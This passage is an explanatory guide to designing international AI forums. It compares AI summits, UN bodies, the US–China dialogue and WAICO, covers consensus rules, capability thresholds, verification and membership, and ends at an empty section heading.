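# How to design an international forum on AI: summits, consensus bodies, verification and capability thresholds

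## What international AI forums are and which ones exist

An international AI forum is a recurring meeting or channel in which governments discuss artificial intelligence. A few can adopt rules that bind their members, but most produce only declarations, shared research, promises from companies, or talks between officials who would otherwise have little reason to meet. Most date from 2023 or later, although diplomats in Geneva have argued about autonomous weapons for more than ten years, and the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich market economies, adopted principles on AI in 2019. Nobody divided the work between these forums in advance, so anyone who wants to build a new one or reform an old one first needs to know what already exists.

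### Kinds of forum

A summit series is a run of high-level meetings that different countries host in turn, with little or no permanent staff. The AI summits are the obvious case: Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in 2023, and South Korea, France and India followed. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, credit the format with the first international declaration on advanced AI safety and with voluntary safety commitments from leading companies, though they also call it "an improvised sequence of summits" that needs more structure. (Their praise calls for a small discount, because people who had organised the earlier summits helped to inform the briefing.)

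A consultation body is a standing forum with a mandate, a fixed membership and rules of procedure, usually without power to bind its members. One example is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. As the United Nations (2026) described it before the meeting, its mandate comes from a General Assembly resolution, every government may attend, and four UN bodies share the work of the secretariat, the permanent staff that prepares meetings, keeps records and follows up on promises. Unlike a summit series, which stops if no government offers to host the next summit, a consultation body meets on a set calendar even when its members have nothing to settle.

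Consensus is a decision rule under which a text passes if no member formally objects. It is a little weaker than unanimity, since a member who dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent, but every member still has a veto. The UN talks on autonomous weapons showed this unusually clearly in late 2026. In October, in a committee of the General Assembly that decides by vote, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument to regulate these weapons. In November the same question came before the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, which decides by consensus. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The conference agreed on a two-year mandate to develop an instrument but left its legal force open.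 Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Ziegler (2026) was less positive in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Both descriptions seem fair. A majority vote would have produced a mandate to negotiate a treaty, but the military powers that objected might well have stayed out of that treaty.

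Forums also differ in who takes part. Official dialogue, which diplomats call Track 1, takes place only between governments. One example is the US–China dialogue on AI, which Presidents Trump and Xi announced in September 2026. Each government issued its own text, and Washington used "Super Intelligence" where Beijing used "AI" to name the subject (both texts are in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

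Semi-official dialogue (Track 1.5) mixes officials with outside experts, so that officials can try out ideas without committing their governments to them. The Oxford workshop behind the briefing by Velasco and colleagues, where organisers of earlier summits discussed the future of the series with researchers, was roughly of this kind. Unofficial dialogue (Track 2) involves only outside experts, who can speak freely but cannot promise anything on a government's behalf. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, for example, Chinese and Western scientists meet to draft joint statements. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, they proposed a list of things that AI systems should never do. Velasco and colleagues also use "Track 1" and "Track 2" in an unrelated sense, for two halves of a summit programme.

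### Why thresholds and checking divide states

A capability threshold is a stated level of what an AI system can do that triggers an agreed duty. For example, governments might agree that any system able to break into well-defended computer networks without human help must pass a joint test before release. A compute threshold works the same way but is based on the amount of computation used in training, which is easier to measure, though a less reliable guide to danger. A red line is a behaviour or use of AI that the parties ban entirely.

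A capability threshold can divide states because it may favour those already ahead. Suppose one country has a system above the threshold and another is two years behind. If a heavy duty, such as a halt to development, applies only to systems built after the agreement, the leader keeps what it has and the follower can never catch up. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works in a similar way. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967, and countries excluded by that date have complained about it for decades. A follower will therefore be suspicious of any threshold just above the leader's current level.

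But the leader is also worried, because it will probably reach the next threshold first and then carry the duty alone while the follower catches up. Which complaint is stronger depends on where the threshold is set, how demanding the duty is, and whether it covers existing systems.

Verification means one party checking that another is keeping an agreement. With AI, each side would like to inspect more than it is willing to show. An inspector can count missiles, but the evidence about AI is in data centres, training records and the model itself. An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a company is below a threshold may also see much of how the company got there, which is a commercial secret. The company's government has a further concern, because the same chips and models may serve its armed forces and an inspection could reveal what those forces can or can't do.

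An agreement without checks depends on trust between governments that have little trust in each other. Trump and Xi reached an understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disclosed it on television, but no written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They also have yet to decide which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough. These missing definitions look like the deeper problem, because nobody can check compliance with a rule whose terms are undefined.

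Rivals who cannot agree on inspection sometimes begin with a confidence-building measure, a modest step meant to reduce misunderstanding, such as giving advance notice of an activity. One such measure is a notification channel, an agreed line for governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up. In mid-November it was still unclear whether the line worked, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

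### The forums as of December 2026

The OECD's AI principles, revised in 2024, are recommendations that non-members can also adopt. The OECD also hosts the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada set up to support responsible AI development. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies in which the European Union also takes part, began its Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI, and the OECD runs the scheme through which companies report how they apply it.

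Military AI has its own summit series, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in The Hague in 2023. Nine countries and the European Union launched a network of government AI testing institutes in November 2024. The network is closer to a technical working group than to a diplomatic forum, because its members run joint tests of AI models and compare their methods.

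The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the newest of the multilateral bodies. China proposed it in July 2025 (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026), and 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. It is outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), although the UN Secretary-General attended the signing. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) does not give a voting rule or a date for a first meeting. The only source for the full membership is a weak one, Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. If its list is right, the founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa but no member of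 the G7 or the European Union.

The next AI summit will take place in Geneva in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). The United Nations has scheduled its next Global Dialogue for New York in May 2027. The United States and China held the first session of their AI dialogue in September 2026 and set the next for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on 聯合新聞網, the website of Taiwan's United Daily News. Points marked "unconfirmed" in the table remain open.

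| Forum | Members | Decision rule | Type of output | Next meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | No fixed membership; the host invites governments and companies | None; each government decides whether to sign | Declarations, company pledges | Geneva, June 2027 |
| UN Global Dialogue and its scientific panel | All UN member states; 40 experts on the panel | No vote on the Dialogue's summary; the co-chairs issue it | Co-chairs' summary (an account on the chairs' own authority); annual scientific report | New York, May 2027 |
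| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Both must agree | Separate national statements; a planned incident channel | Second session set for 27 November 2026; outcome unconfirmed |
| OECD | 38 members; other countries can adopt the AI principles | Consensus | Non-binding recommendations, reports | Committees meet through the year |
| G7 | Seven governments and the EU | Consensus | Leaders' statements, voluntary code for companies | 2027 summit, under the US presidency |
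| REAIM (military AI) | No fixed membership; the host invites | None; each government decides whether to endorse | Non-binding declarations | Unconfirmed |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | 128 parties to the convention | Consensus | Draft instrument and advice on its legal force, within two years | Expert group, during the two-year mandate; dates unconfirmed |
| Network of government testing institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Unconfirmed | Joint tests, technical guidance | Unconfirmed |
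| WAICO | 29 founding countries | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The first thing to look for in the table is probably whether a forum is open to both the United States and China. Five are: the AI summits, the UN Global Dialogue, REAIM, the talks on autonomous weapons and the two countries' own dialogue. The G7 and the testing network include the United States but not China, while WAICO includes China but not the United States. Few countries take part in both of these kinds of forum, but Kenya helped launch the testing network and is on the published list of WAICO's founders.

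A forum can include a government that does not want to be governed by it. VOA reported after the Shenzhen summit that Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". In the same weeks, his Treasury Secretary was preparing talks with China on how to test advanced models before release. The two positions are compatible because bilateral talks commit the United States only to what it agrees to.

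Few of these forums can make binding rules. The talks on autonomous weapons have an established route to a treaty text, because the parties can add a protocol to the existing convention, but a single objection can block it. WAICO's powers are too unclear to judge. The UN Global Dialogue and the next AI summit fall within about a month of each other in 2027, and many foreign ministries will have to prepare for both with the same few staff. Velasco and colleagues were already warning of a crowded field in early 2025, before WAICO or the US–China dialogue existed.

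### The decisions a designer faces

Velasco and colleagues break the design of a summit series into five elements: hosting, secretariat, participants, agenda and frequency. The list is a good one for summits. It has no entry for how the members adopt a text, presumably because a government that dislikes a summit declaration can simply not sign it, and a standing body cannot avoid the question so easily. A designer who has not yet chosen between the two needs a longer list:

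1. Which AI systems and uses should the forum cover, and which governments, companies and experts should take part?
2. If it is to be a summit series, who hosts, how often do leaders meet, and who keeps track of promises between one host and the next?
3. If it is to be a standing consultation body, what can it adopt, and what happens to a text when one member objects?
4. Do two rival powers need a direct channel of their own, and what should pass through it?
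5. Should capability thresholds be on the agenda, and if so, what duty begins when a system crosses one?
6. How much checking does the agreement need, and which secrets would the checks expose?
7. Would a regional forum do the job better, or do part of it sooner?
8. What would count as evidence that the forum works? It is best to settle this before the first meeting, while nobody yet has a record to defend.

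## Setting the scope and choosing who takes part

A forum's scope, the range of issues it takes up, constrains who should take part. A forum on the most powerful AI systems needs the few governments with jurisdiction over the companies that build them, while a forum on jobs or culture has little reason to exclude anyone. The choice of participants can also widen the scope, because once ninety governments have accepted an invitation, each wants the agenda to include an issue that matters at home.

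### Three possible scopes

Velasco and colleagues compare three scopes for the AI summits. All three include "advanced AI", which they define as systems at least as capable as the most powerful ones today. (It matters whether "today" stays fixed. If it does, the category will eventually take in ordinary products, and if it doesn't, the forum has to keep deciding what it covers.)

The narrowest scope covers only the safety of advanced AI, which was roughly the agenda at Bletchley. This lets a small group concentrate on serious risks, but it can make the forum look preoccupied with danger, and governments that mainly want access to the technology have little reason to attend.

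A somewhat wider scope also covers the benefits of the same systems, such as faster scientific discovery and fairer access, as the Seoul summit did in 2024. This attracts more governments and keeps the subject fairly narrow. Velasco and colleagues list no drawback, but the benefits may take over the programme because they are more pleasant to announce than restrictions.

The widest scope adds topics that don't depend on advanced AI, such as misinformation and the future of work. It gives almost every country a reason to attend. It also brings in many more technology companies, along with the disputes over how to regulate social media.

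France chose the widest scope for the Paris summit in February 2025. It invited about 90 countries and made safety part of one of several tracks, according to GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*. The gains included a week of side events with thousands of participants, as described in Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit*, by a member of the summit's steering committee. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* also reports two new initiatives, a coalition on environmentally sustainable AI and a public-interest foundation called Current AI, whose government backers include Chile, Kenya and Nigeria.

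Safety did worse at the Paris summit. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes the leaked draft of the summit statement as vague and barely acknowledging the aims of Bletchley. It also cites a report that the United States had insisted that the statement leave out existential risk, and the US vice president told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. A narrower agenda would have met the same objection, so Paris is weak evidence that a wide scope ruins work on safety, though it is decent evidence that a wide scope can produce new institutions.

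### The two-track proposal

Velasco and colleagues propose keeping both the narrow and the wide agenda, with different participants for each. A core track would work on the governance of advanced AI, and any political declarations would come mainly from this track. An open track, with many more countries, would discuss how AI can serve the public interest. They first proposed this just before the Paris summit and renewed the proposal in July 2026, after the Paris and Delhi summits had both attracted large crowds.

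They suggest four criteria for membership of the core track: national AI capabilities, jurisdiction over the developers of the most advanced systems, a concentration of expert talent, and existing or emerging regulation. On this basis they name sixteen potential members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

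Velasco and colleagues set no minimum for any of the four criteria and do not require a country to meet them all, so the same criteria could justify many other lists. The EU and five of its member states hold six of the sixteen places on the list, while Africa and Latin America hold none. The list includes every member of the network of government testing institutes except Kenya. Thirteen governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration would move to the open track, including Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia.

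Velasco and colleagues say that someone must set the criteria and review them periodically, but they don't say who. Since core members would also choose the hosts and sit on the steering committee, the first members would probably judge everyone who applied after them. Under the plan, only core members could host, but Switzerland, the next host, is not one of the sixteen. The United Arab Emirates, which is one, will co-chair the Geneva summit and host the following one in 2028 (Middle East AI News, *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit*, 2026).

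Excluded states may not accept what the core group decides. Velasco and colleagues reply that poorer countries already have a voice in global institutions that deal with AI more broadly, and that the summits should work closely with the UN. But this would still give those countries no part in the core group's decisions. They also have alternatives, such as WAICO, the organisation that China proposed, whose published list of founders includes Brazil and Indonesia.

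How much a country's exclusion matters depends on what the core group agrees to. If its members promise to test their own companies' models before release, the agreement doesn't need acceptance from a country outside the group, such as Chile. If they agree on limits for models that anyone can download and run, a government outside the group can undo the agreement by ignoring it. A commentator in *The UK AI Safety Summit* (Science in Parliament, 2024) worried that those absent from Bletchley might want to use "unregulated models of their own". The proposal would be easier to defend if it published a minimum for each criterion and let a body outside the core group judge the applications.

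### How membership, scope and control depend on the problem

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), offer a more general way to think about these choices. (Snidal is also an author of the summit briefing.) They assume that states design institutions deliberately, to solve particular problems, so the right design depends on which problem is worst. They call their predictions conjectures, because they argue for them informally and do not derive them from a model. Those on membership, scope and control come to this:

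| As this grows | Expect | Because |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive to cheat | Fewer members, more linked issues | A small group can reserve the benefits for members; a state that cheats on one issue can lose out on another |
| Conflict over who gains most | More members, more linked issues | There are more partners and topics to trade with |
| Doubt about what other governments want | Fewer members | A costly entry test puts off those that don't intend to comply |
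| Number and variety of states | More linked issues, less control for each state | States with different priorities can trade; many vetoes would paralyse the group |
| Inequality of contributions | Unequal control | States that contribute most demand more say |
| Doubt about the consequences of an agreement | More control for each state, such as a veto | Governments want protection from surprises |

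Advanced AI raises both of the first two problems, cheating and the division of gains. A government or company could gain a good deal by secretly training a system beyond an agreed limit, which is a reason to keep the group small. But a limit would also preserve the lead of whoever is ahead, which is a reason to bring in more states. Koremenos and colleagues recognise this conflict and address it by restricting membership to deal with cheating and widening the scope to deal with the division of gains.

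The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an example of a wider scope. It offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. An AI forum could offer computing power, or help with testing, to governments that accept limits. Benefits belong on the agenda more because they can persuade governments to accept restrictions than because they make the forum look balanced.

It also exposes a weakness in the two-track proposal, which negotiates restrictions in one track and benefits in the other. Core members could still trade concessions with each other, but a country in the open track would have nothing to bargain with, because that track doesn't cover the restrictions others want it to accept. Linking issues has drawbacks too. Bargaining takes longer, any member can hold up the whole package to extract a concession, and failure on one issue can prevent agreement on the rest.

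The conjectures on control also conflict when applied to AI. In a large forum, each government has to give up some control or nothing will pass. But nobody knows how advanced AI will affect national power, so every government has a strong reason to keep its veto. A universal forum that tries to write rules for advanced AI will probably face both pressures.

*Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (Roger, 2016) examines informal bodies, which have much in common with the AI summits, and calls explanations of this type "weak and incomplete". A list of sixteen may depend less on the nature of the problem than on who was already involved.

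### Small clubs or universal membership

Most of the argument about the size of international forums comes from climate policy. Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, starts from the "law of the least ambitious program", which holds that if every country must consent to an agreement, the least willing one sets the level of ambition. He proposes negotiating only among the countries that matter most. Falkner (2015) groups several similar proposals under the name minilateralism, which means bargaining in a small group instead of among all states. The World Economic Forum (2015) criticized the UN climate talks, which include all states, saying that they had legitimacy but had also served as "a cover for inaction".

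Defenders of universal membership can answer that a club's rules bind only its members. The Kyoto Protocol set emission limits only for rich countries, and most of the later growth in emissions came from countries without limits. Koremenos and colleagues likewise say that excluded states may evade or undermine the rules. A universal forum also includes countries that are affected by a technology they don't control, and governments find it harder to denounce rules they helped write.

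The club's supporters can fairly reply that a club can start small and grow. *Side payments* considers one method, in which the first members pay others to join. But to grow, a club must have something to offer, and Green (2015), in *The strength of weakness*, doubts that many climate clubs do. A real club gives its members benefits that it can deny to outsiders. Green calls clubs with loose membership and small benefits "pseudo-clubs". She argues that these can still be useful because they settle technical questions, such as how to measure emissions, and are easy to join.

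By this test, the AI summits so far are mostly pseudo-clubs. Signing a declaration requires little of a country, and a country that doesn't sign loses almost nothing. Shared test results or early warning of a dangerous model would be a real benefit of membership, but a club that withheld such a warning from non-members would make everyone less safe, including its own members.

The case for a small group is stronger for advanced AI than for climate, at least for now. Every economy produces emissions, while a handful of companies in a few countries build the most capable AI systems. An agreement among those countries' governments would immediately cover most of the problem. How long that remains true depends on how fast the ability to build such systems spreads. Victor himself later warned against relying too heavily on clubs, since the solutions must eventually reach everyone. He recommended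 clubs that stay open to new members, alongside broader programmes.

The two sides are partly talking about different jobs for a forum. Consensus among all states is a poor way to draft a demanding rule quickly, but a universal forum can instead hear complaints and decide whether a small group's work deserves wider support. The UN Global Dialogue already brings all governments together, so a new universal forum would add little. A small group that reports to the Dialogue and has a published route to membership would overlap less with existing bodies.

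### What status to give AI companies

AI companies know more about their systems than most governments do, and they would have to carry out much of what a forum decides. Velasco and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google DeepMind, want the leading companies in the core track but are inconsistent about the terms. In one place they propose adding the companies to the track, and in another they propose giving them only observer status. They say that leaving companies out would strengthen the role of governments but somewhat reduce the forum's technical depth and practical effect.

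At Bletchley, companies took part in the discussions but only governments signed the declaration, so the declaration gave companies nothing specific to do. In Seoul, companies signed their own document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, and promised to present their risk management plans by the Paris summit.

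A promise to present a plan is easy to keep. Signing still let outsiders check whether a named company had met its deadline, but it gave no one the power to act against a company that missed it.

An agreement can also cover companies that have no seat in the forum. Koremenos and colleagues describe the OECD's anti-bribery convention, under which each government passes and enforces laws against bribery by its own firms, and a central inspection system checks that it does. Passing laws takes longer than making a pledge because parliaments have to act, but a company can't withdraw from a law when its strategy changes.

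Full voting membership is the hardest status to defend for companies, because a company could block a rule about its own products, and a country with several large developers would in effect have several votes. A sensible arrangement is for companies to advise on drafts as observers and sign promises about their own conduct, while only governments decide on rules. Some sessions should be closed to companies, since governments may need to discuss how to restrain them.

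### The dispute over inviting China to Bletchley Park

Choosing participants can be contentious, as it was when Britain invited China to the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, said in September that Britain couldn't protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations, according to HuffPost UK's *China Invited To UK AI Summit Despite Commons Spy Row*. Iain Duncan Smith, a former leader of the governing Conservative Party, thought engaging with China made Britain look weak.

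The United States and other allies were hesitant too. The chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, said China would not be at "every single part of the summit", according to *U.K. Chancellor Jeremy Hunt defends China's invitation to AI summit*. A week before the meeting, the former prime minister Liz Truss wrote to her successor Rishi Sunak, asking him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that China saw AI as a means of state control and that nobody could reasonably expect it to keep to anything agreed at the summit (quoted in HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*). Sunak kept the invitation open but still couldn't say for certain whether Chinese officials would come (LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023)).

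China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day with the other invited governments. On the second day, a smaller group of leaders, without China, agreed to a separate statement on safety testing.

In Koremenos and colleagues' terms, Truss was worried about cheating and about what China really wanted, both of which are good reasons to restrict membership. Cleverly worried that an agreement on AI risk without China would leave out much of the risk. I think Cleverly was right about the declaration and Truss was right about plans for testing unreleased models. The declaration contained no duty China could break and no secret it could take home, so excluding China would have protected very little. The testing plans are more sensitive. Britain split the programme, which secured China's signature on the general text and kept the more sensitive discussion among closer partners.

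China's signature on the declaration reveals little about its intentions, because signing required little of it. Koremenos and colleagues make the same point about membership in general. The invitation did set a precedent, as China was also invited to the Seoul summit, where a Chinese company signed the commitments. It is unknown whether any of this changed how Chinese developers handle risk.

### A procedure for choosing

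Choosing who should attend is easier if organizers work back from the result they want, rather than starting with a guest list, as often happens. Suppose the aim is again to jointly test, before release, AI systems that can break into well-defended networks.

1. Name the result precisely enough that an outsider could tell whether it had happened. "Cooperation on AI security" fails this test, while "no such system goes on sale before the joint test" passes it.
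2. List who could defeat the result by staying outside. Here that means the governments with jurisdiction over the leading developers, certainly the United States and China, and any country to which a developer could move to avoid the test. The developers themselves belong on the list too.
3. Invite everyone on that list, with the companies as observers. If a government sees no gain in coming, add something it wants to the agenda, such as help with defending its own networks. If the list is too long for real bargaining, choose a narrower result and start again.
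4. Add the governments that others need to see in the room before they will accept the result. They should include countries that would suffer the attacks without building the systems, and they should have a say in the rules for admitting new members. Kenya, which already belongs to the testing network, would be a good first choice.

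## Running a summit series

A government that hosts an AI summit has no authority over its guests and no permanent staff to support it. Its main advantage is that ministers or heads of government will appear in public on a set date and want something to announce. Since 2023, hosts have used this to obtain declarations, company promises and a widely read scientific report. Each host has also changed the focus of the summits.

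### How a host makes a summit

No rule decides who hosts. UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of papers that the Swiss communications and foreign ministries wrote for the cabinet (the Federal Council), refers to an informal "troika" of the previous, current and next hosts. Switzerland campaigned for more than two years. Albert Rösti, the communications minister, expressed interest at Bletchley Park in 2023 and again in Paris in February 2025. The Federal Council backed the idea that June, and officials began working closely with India, the next host. At the end of the year they were still waiting for India's formal agreement. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), the final decision was to come at the Delhi summit. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced it there on 19 February 2026, as Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027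 global AI summit* (2026) reported. India seems to have had an informal veto.

The host also has to find money and decide how senior its guests should be. UVEK and EDA put the cost of the British summit at about 43 million Swiss francs. For the French summit, they give 13 million euros without security in one paper and about 11 million francs in another. They expected that inviting heads of government to Geneva would add several million francs for security and protocol alone. They also warned the cabinet that Switzerland could not hold the summit unless someone covered a gap of two million francs. Lack of money probably rules out some countries as hosts.

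Each head of government appoints a sherpa, a personal representative who negotiates the declaration in the months before the summit. A prominent host makes the event more visible, and sherpas can use that visibility to get commitments from the other participants, according to the Oxford briefing on the summits by Velasco and colleagues. Henry de Zoete, who co-wrote the briefing, was a co-lead sherpa for Britain at Seoul.

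The host drafts the declaration, circulates it and revises it in response to objections. A revised draft of the New Delhi declaration reached EU member states' telecommunications officials on 10 February 2026, nine days before the date on the declaration. That draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), still has blanks for the number and names of the endorsing countries. With so little time left, a government could probably ask for changes to the wording but not to the overall approach.

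Most of what leaders announce at a summit is prepared before they arrive. While the diplomats argue over wording, other officials gather announcements so that the host has something to show even if the declaration disappoints. India had seven themes and prepared at least one product for each, such as a charter on access to AI and a handbook on training workers. For Geneva, the Swiss have appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who ran the CERN laboratory until 2025. Her duties include recruiting senior participants and helping to start initiatives, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office.

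Governments can sign late. India published its list of endorsers on 21 February, the day after the summit closed, and three more countries joined afterwards. The handover to the next host also takes months. On 1 December 2026, Indian and Swiss officials and researchers met in Bengaluru to discuss public AI infrastructure, as part of the preparatory events that Switzerland calls the "Road to Geneva" (Business News This Week, *India and Switzerland Explore Partnership to Build*). Access to infrastructure had been a central theme of the Delhi summit, so handovers between consecutive hosts may preserve the previous host's subject better than the series' original one.

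### Four hosts, four subjects

Britain held the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 to get governments to agree on the risks of the most capable AI systems. It invited 27 countries and the European Union, and all of them signed the Bletchley Declaration with Britain. They promised to study the risks together and to base their policies on what they found. The declaration set no deadlines, but it committed the governments to meet again. Britain and the United States also each announced an institute to test advanced models.

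South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit in May 2024. South Korea kept almost all of the Bletchley agenda, but safety now shared the programme with innovation and inclusivity, and all three appeared in the titles of the summit's texts. The leaders of ten countries and the EU met online and adopted the Seoul Declaration. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then endorsed a longer statement with several agreements, including one to work on thresholds for severe risks. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not endorse the statement. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments that were more specific than the governments' promises.

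France made a sharper break in February 2025. It renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and according to UVEK and EDA it concentrated on using AI in the public interest and on presenting France as a centre of technology. Severe risks were no longer central to the agenda. The Swiss officials recall governments outbidding one another with investment promises worth hundreds of billions. About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States refused to sign, as did Britain, which had started the series at Bletchley fifteen months earlier. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security. In his speech, the American vice president, JD Vance, warned against heavy regulation and promised that his government would defend the American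 lead.

India called its summit the AI Impact Summit and promised to spread AI's benefits. This time the United States and Britain both signed the declaration, along with China, Russia and France, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The first count was 88, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. Both figures include international organisations as well as countries. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*, for example, lists the EU and a UN agricultural fund among the endorsers. It also says that about 118 countries took part, so around thirty attended without signing.

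The Delhi declaration was easy to sign. The draft of 10 February uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". Governments only "take note" of most of the Indian products, which in diplomatic language means that they acknowledge them without approving them. Sherpas may have changed some of this in the last nine days, but the adopted text, as reprinted in NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*, opens with nearly the same words. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, emphasised investment instead, saying that the country had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments during the summit. That figure comes from the host and may include projects that companies would have announced anyway.

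Britain said it refused to sign in Paris in 2025 because the text had too little on national security. Its signature in Delhi in 2026 casts some doubt on that explanation, since the Delhi draft had less on the subject, with one paragraph on the security of AI systems. A more likely explanation is that Britain did not want to sign a text that the United States had rejected, a problem that did not arise in 2026. British ministers denied in 2025 that they were following Washington.

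The number of signatures roughly tripled between Bletchley and Delhi, partly because the later hosts invited many more countries and partly because they asked for less. A designer who measures success by signatures will end up writing declarations that ask for less, as Delhi's did.

### The case for letting hosts choose

The main criticism of the series is that a host that wants to talk about something else can interrupt work that takes years, such as testing dangerous models. The next host may also not ask companies and governments about the promises they made to the previous one. Before Paris, Velasco and colleagues observed that each summit's focus had followed its host's national priorities, and that the early hosts happened to have expertise in AI safety that later ones might lack.

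The best argument against fixing a summit's subject in advance, also given in the briefing, is that hosts agree to do the work because they can shape the event. A president who can present the summit as his own will call other presidents about it. If a committee chooses the subject beforehand, the host is left with the logistics, and leaders may send their deputies. The briefing also gives another explanation for the high-level interest so far, which is that the British and French leaders were personally determined to make their summits work.

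The Swiss papers are unusually good evidence on this point because ministers wrote them to persuade colleagues rather than the public. UVEK and EDA list five goals for a Geneva summit. Three concern Switzerland: advertising Swiss AI research, encouraging Swiss firms to use AI, and protecting Geneva's position as a diplomatic centre. The ministries say that UN headquarters wants to move digital policy to New York, and that Gulf states and other European countries are trying to attract international organisations. The other two are to act as a bridge between rival powers and to promote AI that respects international law. A host with these motives needs some freedom, but a summit on almost any AI topic, including safety, could satisfy most of them.

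Climate diplomacy suggests that governments would still offer to host an AI summit if they had less say over its subject. A treaty sets the subject of the annual UN climate conference, and the host can only add minor themes of its own, yet governments compete to hold it. Australia and Türkiye both campaigned for years for the 2026 conference, and neither gave way until late 2025. An AI summit has less prestige and no treaty to keep delegates coming, so a less flexible subject might put off a few potential hosts, but it is very unlikely to put off all of them.

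### A series that kept its subject

The REAIM summits on military AI are a useful comparison because successive hosts have kept to one subject. At The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for the responsible military use of AI. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 governments, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final text, and the United States and China did not.

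REAIM kept a fixed subject and still lost the countries that matter most to it. Its texts had become more concrete, which gave military powers more to object to, and the American government had also changed. Two weeks after A Coruña, the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Whether major powers sign seems to depend much more on what a text would require of them than on the consistency of the series.

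For REAIM, 35 signatures on a demanding text can be worth more than 90 on an empty one, depending on which governments sign. The 35 can coordinate their own armed forces and build a position for later negotiations, but they can't reassure one another about the forces of governments outside the group. For a series that aims at restraint between rivals, losing both leading powers is a serious failure even if the text has improved.

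### The International AI Safety Report

The most durable product of the AI summits is the International AI Safety Report, which governments have never had to adopt. At Bletchley, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead a review of the science of AI risk, modelled on the reviews that inform climate policy. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, the first full report just before Paris, and the second just before Delhi. Shorter updates appeared between the full reports because a yearly review goes out of date quickly.

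The writing works roughly as follows. Bengio, as chair, agrees on the structure with a small group of lead writers. Researchers then draft chapters on what general-purpose AI systems can do, which risks they pose and how well existing methods reduce those risks. They summarise published evidence and say where experts disagree. The drafts go to outside reviewers and to a panel with members from about 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, and the writers decide which comments to accept. A secretariat at Britain's AI Security Institute organises the work. The early version involved 75 experts and the second full report more than 100.

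Two choices in this arrangement matter for anyone who wants to copy it. The report contains no policy recommendations, so a government can accept its account of the evidence without accepting anyone's remedy. Governments also nominate the panel but can't veto any of the report's text. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary of each report line by line. That procedure is slow, but it makes it awkward for a government to dispute the findings later. The AI report was designed without this step, giving up that advantage for speed and independence.

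The report survived two changes in the summit's subject because its staff and budget don't depend on the host. The summit gives it little more than a publication date and some press attention. But this independence also makes it easy for the host to ignore the report. The second full report came out on 3 February 2026, and India's draft declaration a week later doesn't mention it. A cautious designer would worry more that the report depends a good deal on one government's money and one scientist's reputation.

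### Proposals for a steadier series

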